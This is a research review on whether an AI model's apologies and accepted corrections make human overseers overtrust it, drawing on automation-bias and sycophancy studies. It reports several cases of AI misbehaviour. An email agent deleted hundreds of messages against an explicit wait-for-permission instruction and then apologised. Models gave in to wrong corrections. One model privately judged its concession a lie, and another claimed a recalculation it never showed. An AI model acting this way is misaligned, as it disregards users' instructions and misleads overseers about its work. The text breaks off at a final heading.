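# Does Seeing a Model Accept Corrections Make Human Overseers Overtrust It?

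## What overtrust after a correction means

Overtrust after a correction occurs when seeing a model accept the correction raises a person's confidence in the model above what its performance warrants. People who supervise AI systems regularly have to correct them. The model usually accepts by apologising or changing its answer, or a notice announces an updated version. These responses show that the correction was received, but they don't show whether the model will do better next time. Overtrust of this kind is part of the study of trust in automation, which long dealt mainly with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers and now extends to language models.

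A case from February 2026 shows the decision involved. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had for weeks let OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's accounts, sort a small "toy" inbox. She then gave it access to her real one and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It cleared out hundreds of emails, and she stopped it only by killing the processes on her computer, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did, that it had violated the instruction and that it was sorry. "It won't happen again," it added, as quoted in Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. The agent also said it had saved the instruction to its memory as a hard rule.

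Yue is the overseer here, the person who judges the system's outputs and decides when to rely on them. Her complaint is a correction: a message to a model that an output, or the reasoning behind it, is wrong. The apology and the new rule are the acceptance. The revision is whatever change there is in how the agent later handles her mail, and it may be nil. She can go on reading every plan before the agent acts, or she can let the new rule do that work for her. (Nothing in the case suggests that an apology had misled her beforehand. By her own account she got overconfident because the agent had done well on unimportant email.)

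### What becomes of a correction

How much an overseer should conclude from a model accepting a correction depends on how the correction is used. Suppose a model files an email as spam and the overseer moves it back to the inbox. That one email is now in the right place, but the model improves only if someone feeds the new label back into it. In active learning, for example, a program picks cases the model is unsure about, asks a person for the right labels, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. Feedback used in retraining can alter every later output, though one label among thousands may alter very little. A correction that fixes one email and a correction that is also used in retraining can look the same to the overseer, who makes the same click in both cases.

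A corrected label also doesn't address the model's reasons. A text classifier may pick the right topic because of an unrelated word, in which case there is no wrong label to fix. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call this being right for the wrong reasons and designed explanatory interactive learning to address it. Their program shows its prediction with the words that weighed most in it, and the person strikes out the irrelevant ones. For each struck word, the program makes several copies of the text, randomising or replacing the word but keeping the label, and retrains on them so that the word stops predicting the topic. The person can then see whether later explanations improve, which a corrected label alone doesn't show. Teso and Kersting intended this to raise or lower trust, depending on what the person sees.

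People usually correct a chatbot by typing a remark. The remark becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply, but it does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The correction therefore does not carry over from one session to the next. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) calls such corrections "episodic". Some users assume that corrections do carry over. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who refer to an earlier chat as if the model could still read it, including one whose laptop had died halfway through a conversation about physics. The model offered to continue that conversation.

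Even within a single chat, a model can accept a correction without fully revising its work. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has polished a memo for a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is really for engineers who need to know why a rollout failed. The assistant adds causes and remedies, but the memo still reads as if it were meant for the board.

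Agents that keep notes between sessions, such as OpenClaw, are an intermediate case. Yue's original instruction existed only in the chat. Her large inbox filled the agent's context window (the limited text a model can consider at once), the software compressed the earlier text, and the instruction was lost. A rule in the memory file survives that compression, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved a user's claims through sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Two turns of editing the notes cut failures in later chats from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent program and from 36.5% to 30.9% in OpenClaw, and editing worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. This is some evidence that a new memory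 entry helps, but much less than "It won't happen again" implies.

### Trust, reliance and perceived accuracy

Much of the later literature uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In their account, this attitude comes from a person's beliefs about a machine, for example that it is right nine times out of ten. Trust then feeds an intention to use the machine, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived accuracy, a person's estimate of the share of cases a model gets right, is one of the beliefs. Reliance is the behaviour, meaning whether the person follows, checks or overrides an output.

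Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching choices. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, by Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), each participant read about a patient and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care, then saw an AI's advice and chose again. Reliance meant switching to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. A questionnaire written for AI health advice was more closely associated with switching than existing general trust questionnaires were, so the wording of the questions affects how well trust appears to predict reliance. The link can also be weak. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists in which trust predicted how far they followed the advice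 but explained only 5.8% of the variance.

Lee and See's chain explains why trust and reliance can differ. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether an attitude leads to an act. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on AI despite doubting it, as a student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) explained: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

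The evidence conflicts on whether trust ratings or reliance is the more sensitive measure. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied how reliable an automated aid was, and found that better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's use of the aid. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, however, use rose and fell with reliability while trust ratings did not change. Participants in that study had to answer once before seeing the advice, which may have changed how they viewed it. A study that records only trust or only reliance could therefore miss an effect of accepted corrections.

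Calibration is the agreement between a person's trust or reliance and the model's actual performance. Overtrust is more trust than that performance justifies. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course and aground. Trust can also be too low, as it was among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The corresponding terms for reliance describe single decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence.

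Lee and See also describe trust as having high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than to the machine as a whole. OpenClaw's new rule concerns asking permission. If the rule made Yue think better of the agent's judgement about which emails matter, she would be extending her trust to a function the rule did not change.

### The measure: excess perceived improvement

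Researchers can compare a perceived accuracy of 85% with how often the model is right, but they can't check a trust score of five out of seven this way. Using perceived accuracy as a stand-in for trust loses little. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people to judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants hardly distinguished between the three questions.

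Let *p* be perceived accuracy and *a* actual accuracy, with 0 for before a revision and 1 for after it. The overseer's error before the revision is *p*₀ − *a*₀, and afterwards it is *p*₁ − *a*₁. A positive error is overtrust and a negative one undertrust. Excess perceived improvement is the change the overseer perceives minus the change that took place:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) − (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

Rearranging the terms shows that this equals the error afterwards minus the error before. Two invented overseers illustrate it:

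| | Perceived accuracy | Actual accuracy | Excess | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer | 70% → 85% | 70% → 73% | 15 − 3 = 12 points | 0 | +12 |
| Second overseer | 60% → 72% | 75% → 76% | 12 − 1 = 11 points | −15 | −4 |

The first overseer was perfectly calibrated before the correction and now overtrusts the model, expecting 15 mistakes in the next hundred outputs when it makes 27. Anyone who plans their checking around that expectation will miss many mistakes. The second overseer read almost as much into the revision, but started with such a low estimate of the model's reliability that overreacting brought the estimate closer to the truth. This person still undertrusts the model, expecting 28 mistakes when it makes 24.

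Excess perceived improvement is therefore different from overtrust, and a study that reports only the rise in people's estimates cannot distinguish between these two overseers. An excess of zero does not rule out overtrust either, since someone who overtrusted by 20 points before the correction may still overtrust by 20 points after it. Such starting errors are common. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants generally believed that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions were more accurate than they were, with no correction involved.

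Both figures also have to refer to the same kind of case. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with the system's overall accuracy and, separately, with its accuracy on the 15 cases each person had seen. For a revision, the fair comparison is with accuracy on fresh cases, meaning cases that played no part in the correction or the training, because the model may have learned only to get the corrected items right.

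### What a decisive experiment needs

Suppose that people correct a model, see it apologise and then rate it 12 points higher than before. The apology may be responsible. So may the act of correcting, or simply another half hour spent with the model. To separate these, an experimenter has to assign people at random to four groups:

| | Sees the model accept | Sees no acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrects the model** | Sends corrections and gets an apology, a changed answer or an update notice | Sends corrections and gets no response |
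| **Does not correct** | Watches someone else's correction succeed, or reads an update notice | Only uses the model |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of acceptance, and comparing the rows gives the effect of correcting. Correcting a model may well lower people's trust in it, as it did in some experiments. A study that compared only the top-left group with the bottom-right one could then find no difference because the two effects had cancelled out.

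The experimenter must also know how much the model actually changed. One option is a simulated update, in which the experimenter tells participants that the model has learned from their feedback when in fact all its outputs were fixed in advance. If the fixed outputs are equally accurate throughout, *a*₁ − *a*₀ is zero and any rise in perceived accuracy is excess. A simulated update cannot show how people respond to a revision that works. To study that, the experimenter must actually revise the model and score it on fresh cases before and after.

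Finally, the experiment needs to measure reliance. After the revision, participants should work through new cases, some of which the model gets wrong, while the experimenter records which outputs they follow, check and override. If participants who saw the model accept a correction let through more wrong outputs than those who didn't, then seeing it did harm, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

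The first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) comes close to this design. Its 107 participants reviewed the output of a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. Some only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The experimenters told some participants that the system would update from their feedback, and others that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. Everyone estimated the system's accuracy after every round. But every group gave feedback, so no group simply used the system, and the experimenters did not measure reliance. They also carried two of the four groups over from an earlier study and recruited the other two later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

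## What an accepted correction shows about a model

When a model apologises, or its developer announces an update, the overseer has some evidence that the model has improved. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. In its odds form the rule is:

odds of improvement after the acceptance = odds before × P(acceptance | improvement) ÷ P(acceptance | no improvement)

The likelihood ratio is P(acceptance | improvement), the probability of seeing an acceptance if the model has improved, divided by P(acceptance | no improvement), the probability of seeing one if it hasn't. If the ratio is 1, the acceptance is no evidence of improvement, because the overseer was equally likely to see it either way.

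Suppose an overseer thinks a correction has a 50% chance of improving the model, and the model accepts 98% of corrections that improve it and 90% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, so seeing the model accept the correction raises the probability of improvement from 50% to about 52%. If the model accepted only 20% of the corrections that didn't improve it, the ratio would be 4.9 and the probability would rise to 83%. The overseer therefore needs to find out how often the model accepts corrections that don't improve it.

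This overseer would learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance. The model refuses 2% of the time when it has improved and 10% of the time when it hasn't, so a refusal lowers the probability that it has improved to 17%. Repeated acceptances may not add much evidence either. Ten in a row would raise the probability to 70% if each were independent evidence, but a model that apologises to everyone would accept all ten corrections whether or not it had improved.

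These percentages are invented, but researchers have measured parts of the problem. Accepting a correction means fewer future mistakes only if the correction is right and the change lasts and extends to similar cases without damaging others. The overseer also needs to have seen a fair sample of the model's work. The model can give the same apology even when one of these conditions fails.

### Models accept wrong corrections too

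Overseers are sometimes mistaken, and a sycophantic model will accept their mistakes as readily as their good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) measured both kinds of acceptance in four small open models. After the model answered a question, the user either insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a reference note that supported the right one. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1% of its right answers when the user insisted and fixed 53.7% of its wrong answers when given the note. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 3.1, so an onlooker who started at even odds that the user was right would move to 76% after seeing this model change its answer.

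For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures were 70.5% and 60.7%. The ratio is below 1, so a changed answer is very slight evidence that the user was wrong. The comparison is rough because the two messages differed in more than being right or wrong. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) calls accepting right suggestions while resisting wrong ones "correction selectivity". Sinha found in seven widely used assistants that a willingness to update did not guarantee this selectivity.

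Larger and newer models do much better on easy questions. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight recent models with their reasoning switched off, then had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. Where the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one. On facts that could be checked in one step, the models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when one clue was enough to refute the user and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16.

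Most of these concessions came on puzzles the model couldn't reliably solve. On the harder puzzles, models conceded 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they couldn't. Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning effort. Both solved nearly all the puzzles, and neither adopted a wrong answer in any of the reasoning conversations.

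How strongly an acceptance suggests that the correction was right therefore depends on the task. Yang and colleagues tested only wrong corrections on these questions, so the 95% acceptance rate assumed here for right ones is a guess. At that rate, an overseer who was 50% sure of a correction would become 99% sure after the model accepted it if it concerned an easy fact, but only 73% sure if it concerned a puzzle the model can't solve. Unfortunately, the stronger evidence is about easy facts, which an overseer can look up anyway.

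Models give in to a mistaken user more often when the user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The conversations started from 100 questions that contained a false assumption. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant of four commercial models, endorsed the false assumption in 25% of cases within five turns and 65% within 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least resistant, endorsed it in 51% and 97%. These failures include a few cases (2% to 8% of questions, depending on the model) in which the model never gave the right position to begin with. The rates are far higher than those Yang and colleagues found for easy facts, probably partly because the simulated user adapted its arguments. Tang and colleagues found that models gave in substantially less often when the user's arguments were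 written in advance.

Few overseers will argue for 25 turns, but what Tang and colleagues found in these conversations matters even for short ones. Where they could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the right position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. In a case like that, the acceptance isn't evidence of any revision.

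### Apologies and changed answers

A model can also apologize without changing its answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". It abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones, so most of its concessions left the answer unchanged.

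A changed answer is better evidence than an apology, though it may be a change for the worse. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it repairs and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. Lee gives the change in accuracy as

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive when *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). This is Bayes' rule in another form. The prior odds that a challenged answer was wrong are (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*, and *c* ÷ *k* is the likelihood ratio. Qwen3-4B, with room for a full reply, started at 66.0% accuracy, repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, and 62% of the changes that mattered were repairs. (Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy.) When Lee cut the replies short, the same model repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared.

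*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that a model with high initial accuracy has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to repair, so a small rate of damage can cancel a much larger rate of repair. By the formula, if Qwen3-4B had started at 95% accuracy with the same two rates, only 14% of those changes would have been repairs. This applies when answers are challenged regardless of whether they are right, as in Lee's test. When an overseer objects only with good reason, the challenged answer is more likely to be wrong, so a change is more likely to be a repair.

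It is also unclear how far Lee's repairs generalise. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied conversational question answering, found that challenges without any content turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. The difference may arise because a model can rework a multiple-choice problem but can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. Feedback with some content probably works better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repaired 90.9% of responses containing a planted error when it had the user's feedback, against 81.7% without it. So a model often fixes the particular answer a user corrects, but much of the time it could have done so without the correction.

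A more useful sign may be whether the model has visibly redone the work. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had models follow two counters through a small program and then disagreed with their answers. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. Sonnet usually wrote out the calculation again, and when it did, 85% to 94% of its replies ended on the correct side. Haiku changed its answer in 98% of the replies where it showed no work. In one of these, it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new wrong value. An overseer who reads only the first sentence of such a reply will mistake it for a real check.

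### How long the change lasts

Even a right correction, properly applied, helps later only if something keeps it. There are three places to keep it:

| Form of the correction | Where it is kept | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in a conversation | The text the model reads before its next reply | The chat ends, or the software drops or compresses older text |
| Stored memory | Saved text that the software adds to later prompts | Someone deletes it, or the model rewrites it |
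| Change of weights | The model itself | Later training overwrites it, or the developer replaces the model |

A model may not even stick to what it said for the whole conversation. *The Narrative Continuity Test* describes models that express uncertainty about a topic in one turn and make a confident assertion about it a few turns later.

Stored memories last longer, but they are only text. *PersistBench* (2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude extract statements about a user from conversations. In the simplest arrangement, which many products use, the software adds all the saved statements to the prompt of each new session, but the model may still not act on them.

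Some systems apply corrections more strictly. The academic search tool in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) saves each correction a user makes to a summary. Whenever it regenerates the summary, it instructs the model to use the corrected wording verbatim and leave out the original. An accepted correction in this tool is therefore some evidence about later outputs, but only for that wording and within that user's workspace.

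Memories that a model rewrites for itself are less dependable. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose notes listed its location as a bathroom and the contents of a metal pot as an unknown substance. The agent then observed a kitchen and an empty pot. Its updated notes had the correct location but still had the mistake about the pot, which remained after several more observations of an empty pot. The location later became wrong again. This is one selected run, and the corrections came from the agent's surroundings, not from a person. Still, anyone who checked the notes just after the first update would have seen the corrected location and might have stopped checking.

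In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, two turns of explicit instructions to edit the notes reduced later failures but left about three quarters of the saved claims in place.

A correction lasts longest when it changes the model's weights, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear that a model "learned" from them. Even then, it isn't permanent. Earlier studies reviewed in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models have particular trouble retaining newly learned obscure facts through later fine-tuning.

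### How far the change spreads

Even if a correction does change the model's weights, the model may still get closely related questions wrong. Research on model editing, which alters a model's weights to replace a particular fact, has shown this for some years. For example, a model edited to give a country a new capital should also answer correctly when asked "Which country is this city the capital of?" *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, summarises a test of about 5,000 edits in which methods that alter the weights made fewer than half of the associated changes. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

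The model may also get the edited fact itself wrong in use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared standard editing tests with tests closer to real use. On one set of questions, the success rate of the editing method MEND fell from 96.7% on the standard test to 28.8% on the more realistic one, and that of another method, ROME, fell from 96.4% to 74.1%. These are older methods, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap. A developer who reported only the standard test could honestly say that a correction had succeeded, even if it failed most of the time in use.

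Fine-tuning can teach a fact more thoroughly but may damage others. Zhang and colleagues trained four open models, each time replacing a true fact with a plausible false one, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then repeated questions about connected facts that the model had answered correctly before. Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a connected one, the updated model got the connected fact wrong about 36% of the time. The damage was still measurable five links away from the updated fact, and it was greater for facts about heavily referenced entities. Rehearsing a small set of popular facts during the update reduced it. The false facts conflicted with much else in the model's training, so a true correction might do less harm. But an overseer who asked only about the corrected fact would not have seen the errors in connected facts.

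Training against one fault can weaken a related ability. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their four models to hold on to right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B became 32.9 points less likely to give in, but also about 50 points less likely to fix a wrong answer when shown evidence. They found a similar trade-off in nine of the 12 combinations of model and data set where the training had reached its aim. A user who had complained that the model gave in too easily could reasonably conclude from its new firmness that it had improved, but that user's next correction, if right, would be more likely to fail.

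Similarly, an agent that recovers from one type of error may be less likely to recover from another. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error during a task recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This gap probably overstates what the agents learned, because some types of error may be easier to recover from every time. In general, a model that complies during training may not comply in other situations.

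### Which cases the overseer sees

An overseer's view of a model depends on the effects of corrections and on which cases come up for correction. In active learning, the machine chooses those cases. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) argue in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* that this can make the machine look better than it is, even if nobody intends it.

An active-learning program mostly selects cases where its model is uncertain, so it can miss whole groups of cases where the model is confident but wrong, which researchers call unknown unknowns. The person corrects the model on the selected cases and sees its predictions and explanations improve on those, but never sees the group where it fails. Popordanoska and colleagues call the resulting distortion narrative bias, and define it as the average loss (a measure of error) on the cases shown minus the model's expected loss on all cases.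 The value is negative when the cases shown make the model look better than it is.

They reversed the measure's sign for their experiments, subtracting the model's score on separate test data from its score on the cases shown, so that overselling is positive. If an overseer takes the cases shown as typical, this difference equals *p* − *a*, the gap between perceived and actual performance.

The first test used artificial data with 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. After 140 queries, an active learner was still selecting points only from the red clusters it had already found. It scored just 0.52 on the test data, where 1 is perfect, but averaged 0.34 higher on the cases it showed.

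The results on real data are mixed. On 15 ordinary data sets, the cases the same learner chose made it look better than it was on three and worse on 12, as one would expect from a program that asks about its hardest cases. When Popordanoska and colleagues planted blind spots in the data by flipping the labels of some clusters and giving them extra weight, the chosen cases made it look better than it was on all 15. Whether machine-chosen cases make a model look too good thus depends on whether it has serious blind spots, and the overseer can't tell that from the cases shown.

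The proposed remedy, explanatory guided learning, lets the person choose the examples. In each round, the program summarises the whole model as a list of rules, usually 5 to 30. One rule from a hepatitis data set predicted death for patients in a certain age range whose alkaline phosphate was above a threshold. A doctor can see that such a rule is wrong and supply an example of a patient who contradicts it. The program adds that example to the training data, retrains the model and writes a new summary.

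In simulations, the method raised the average score on the artificial data to 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the better of two active learners. On most of the real data sets it did about as well as its competitors, and it had the lowest narrative bias throughout. The bias result is weaker than it looks, because the simulated supervisor already knew the right answers and was programmed to pick mistakes. A person who sees mainly mistakes won't overestimate the model but may well underestimate it. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that a low figure for their method means only that the summary helps to find bad mistakes. No people took part, so the test doesn't show that human supervisors would end up better calibrated.

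Reading rules also takes more effort than answering questions one at a time. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using the summaries occasionally, or when further questions from the machine stop making a difference. They think the extra work is worthwhile where overestimating a bad model would be harmful.

With a chatbot or an email agent, no program selects the cases, but the sample can be just as misleading. Yue had weeks of evidence from her toy inbox, but all of it was about unimportant email. After a correction, people naturally check the example that prompted it, which is the case most likely to have improved. They can only find out whether anything else has improved by testing new cases.

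### How much one fault matters

Even if the correction is right and permanent, applies to every case with the same fault, and breaks nothing, the overseer can still expect too much, because one fault may account for very little of a model's total error.

If a model errs on 20% of cases and one fault causes 2% of those errors, completely correcting that fault lowers the error rate by 0.4 percentage points, to 19.6%. In a thousand cases, the model would make 196 mistakes instead of 200. An overseer who correctly expected 80% accuracy before the correction and expects 85% afterward would have an excess perceived improvement of 4.6 percentage points, even though the correction worked perfectly.

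Experience is unlikely to fix this. The overseer should expect 19.6 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 20, a difference too small to notice when chance alone moves the count up or down by about four. But they will notice that one particular mistake, perhaps an annoying one, has stopped happening.

A gain this small is also easy to lose. The model was right on 80% of cases before the correction. If the correction makes it wrong on one in 200 of those, the new errors add 0.4 percentage points and bring the error rate back to 20%.

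### When acceptance does predict improvement

The same reasoning can justify a large increase in trust. If the fault had caused half of the model's errors, a complete fix would have cut the error rate from 20% to 10%. An overseer who still expected 80% accuracy because the model always says it has learned would undertrust it by 10 percentage points.

Acceptance can be strong evidence too, if it rarely appears without a real change. An apology is weak evidence because a model can apologize without changing. A training log showing that the corrections went into the data is stronger evidence, and a notice that the developer issues only after the retrained model has passed a test is stronger still. The likelihood ratio of 4.9 in the opening example came from this more selective kind of acceptance.

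In some documented cases, corrections that entered training also did what people wanted. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which laypeople quickly adapted spam filters to their needs by correcting the filters' explanations, and scientists used such corrections to stop models relying on misleading cues in their data. Many email users have the same few complaints about their spam filter, so a correction can address a common fault, and the user will soon see whether it worked.

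The fine-tuning results of Ma and colleagues support the same conclusion, despite the side effects. Training models not to give in under pressure made three of the four give in less often on held-out questions, on all four data sets. An overseer who knew about this training would have been right to expect those three models to hold firm more often. But the same kind of training made the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, give in more often on all four data sets. It had been the most resistant before training, so it had less room to improve.

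## Experiments on overreliance on automation and explanations

The worry that a model's apology will make an overseer less vigilant comes mostly from laboratory experiments on a broader problem, which is that people often accept wrong outputs they could have caught. These experiments measure how readily people rely too much on a system and what makes them do so more. In most of them, nobody corrects the system and it never changes, so applying the results to corrections takes a further argument. Some of the same evidence also counts against the worry.

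### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it. For example, an overseer of an email agent might approve deleting a message that is plainly important. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, such as when the overseer misses an urgent message because the agent didn't flag it.

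Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links automation bias to complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They think attention also plays a large part in automation bias. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

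Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, are more hopeful about training. They searched several fields with healthcare in mind, and 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved met their criteria. They list several things that may reduce the bias, including training, stressing that users are accountable, showing up-to-date confidence levels with the advice, and giving information instead of a recommendation. The size of the bias also varied with workload, time pressure, task complexity, the user's experience, and trust and confidence. "Training" can mean anything from a one-line warning to long practice with an aid that sometimes fails, which may be why the two reviews disagree about it. Goddard and colleagues also note that most research finds that decision aids improve overall performance, even though they introduce new errors.

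Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, where the advice was hard to verify. They also found that few studies reported whether people with an aid made significantly more errors than a control group. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many errors the aid caused, since some people would have made the same mistake alone.

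In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers, so the gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading unaided. Because every reader saw the same ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to overreliance.

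### Explanations

Apologies and explanations are both text that comes with a model's output and may make the model seem more competent, but researchers have studied explanations much more. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They picked the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, compared with 82–87% for people, and on 65% of the logic questions, compared with 67% for people.

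Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. The explanation for a review highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer, while the explanation for a logic question was a short argument that one of the researchers had written or condensed from a test-preparation book. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every item whether they had been right and earned a bonus for accuracy.

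On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer 88%. On no task did any kind of explanation do significantly better than showing the recommendation and confidence without one. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

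Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy, and some arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. Let *a* again be the AI's accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers by *r* and of wrong answers by *w*. With two possible answers, their own accuracy changes by

*ar* − (1 − *a*)*w*

If *r* and *w* are equal, this is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. An explanation that makes people more agreeable will therefore improve their results even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. In one of the earlier studies, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with an explained AI that scored 87.0% by itself. Accepting the AI's advice 10 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have added 7.4 points to their accuracy, and always accepting it would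 have raised their accuracy to 87.0%. Across the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues compared, people likewise did better with an explained AI than alone, but worse than the AI did by itself.

Some other experiments have found benefits that are harder to attribute to agreeableness. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites one in which explanations phrased as questions improved people's judgement of logic more than explanations that stated causes.

 

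Another experiment listed in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* used explanations that show which parts of two images correspond, and these made people and AI more accurate together. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) cites a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival in which explanations also improved decisions. Explanations probably helped when people could check them against something in front of them, such as a picture or a step of reasoning. The arguments for the AI's answers to the logic questions, by contrast, were plausible whether those answers were right or wrong.

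Making people more suspicious of the AI is not enough either. Bansal and colleagues showed people reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. They then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer didn't help them find a better one. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave a debugging exercise to 234 people who were looking for deceptive reviews. The exercise did not improve their estimates of the AI's performance or their choices about when to rely on it.

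### First impressions

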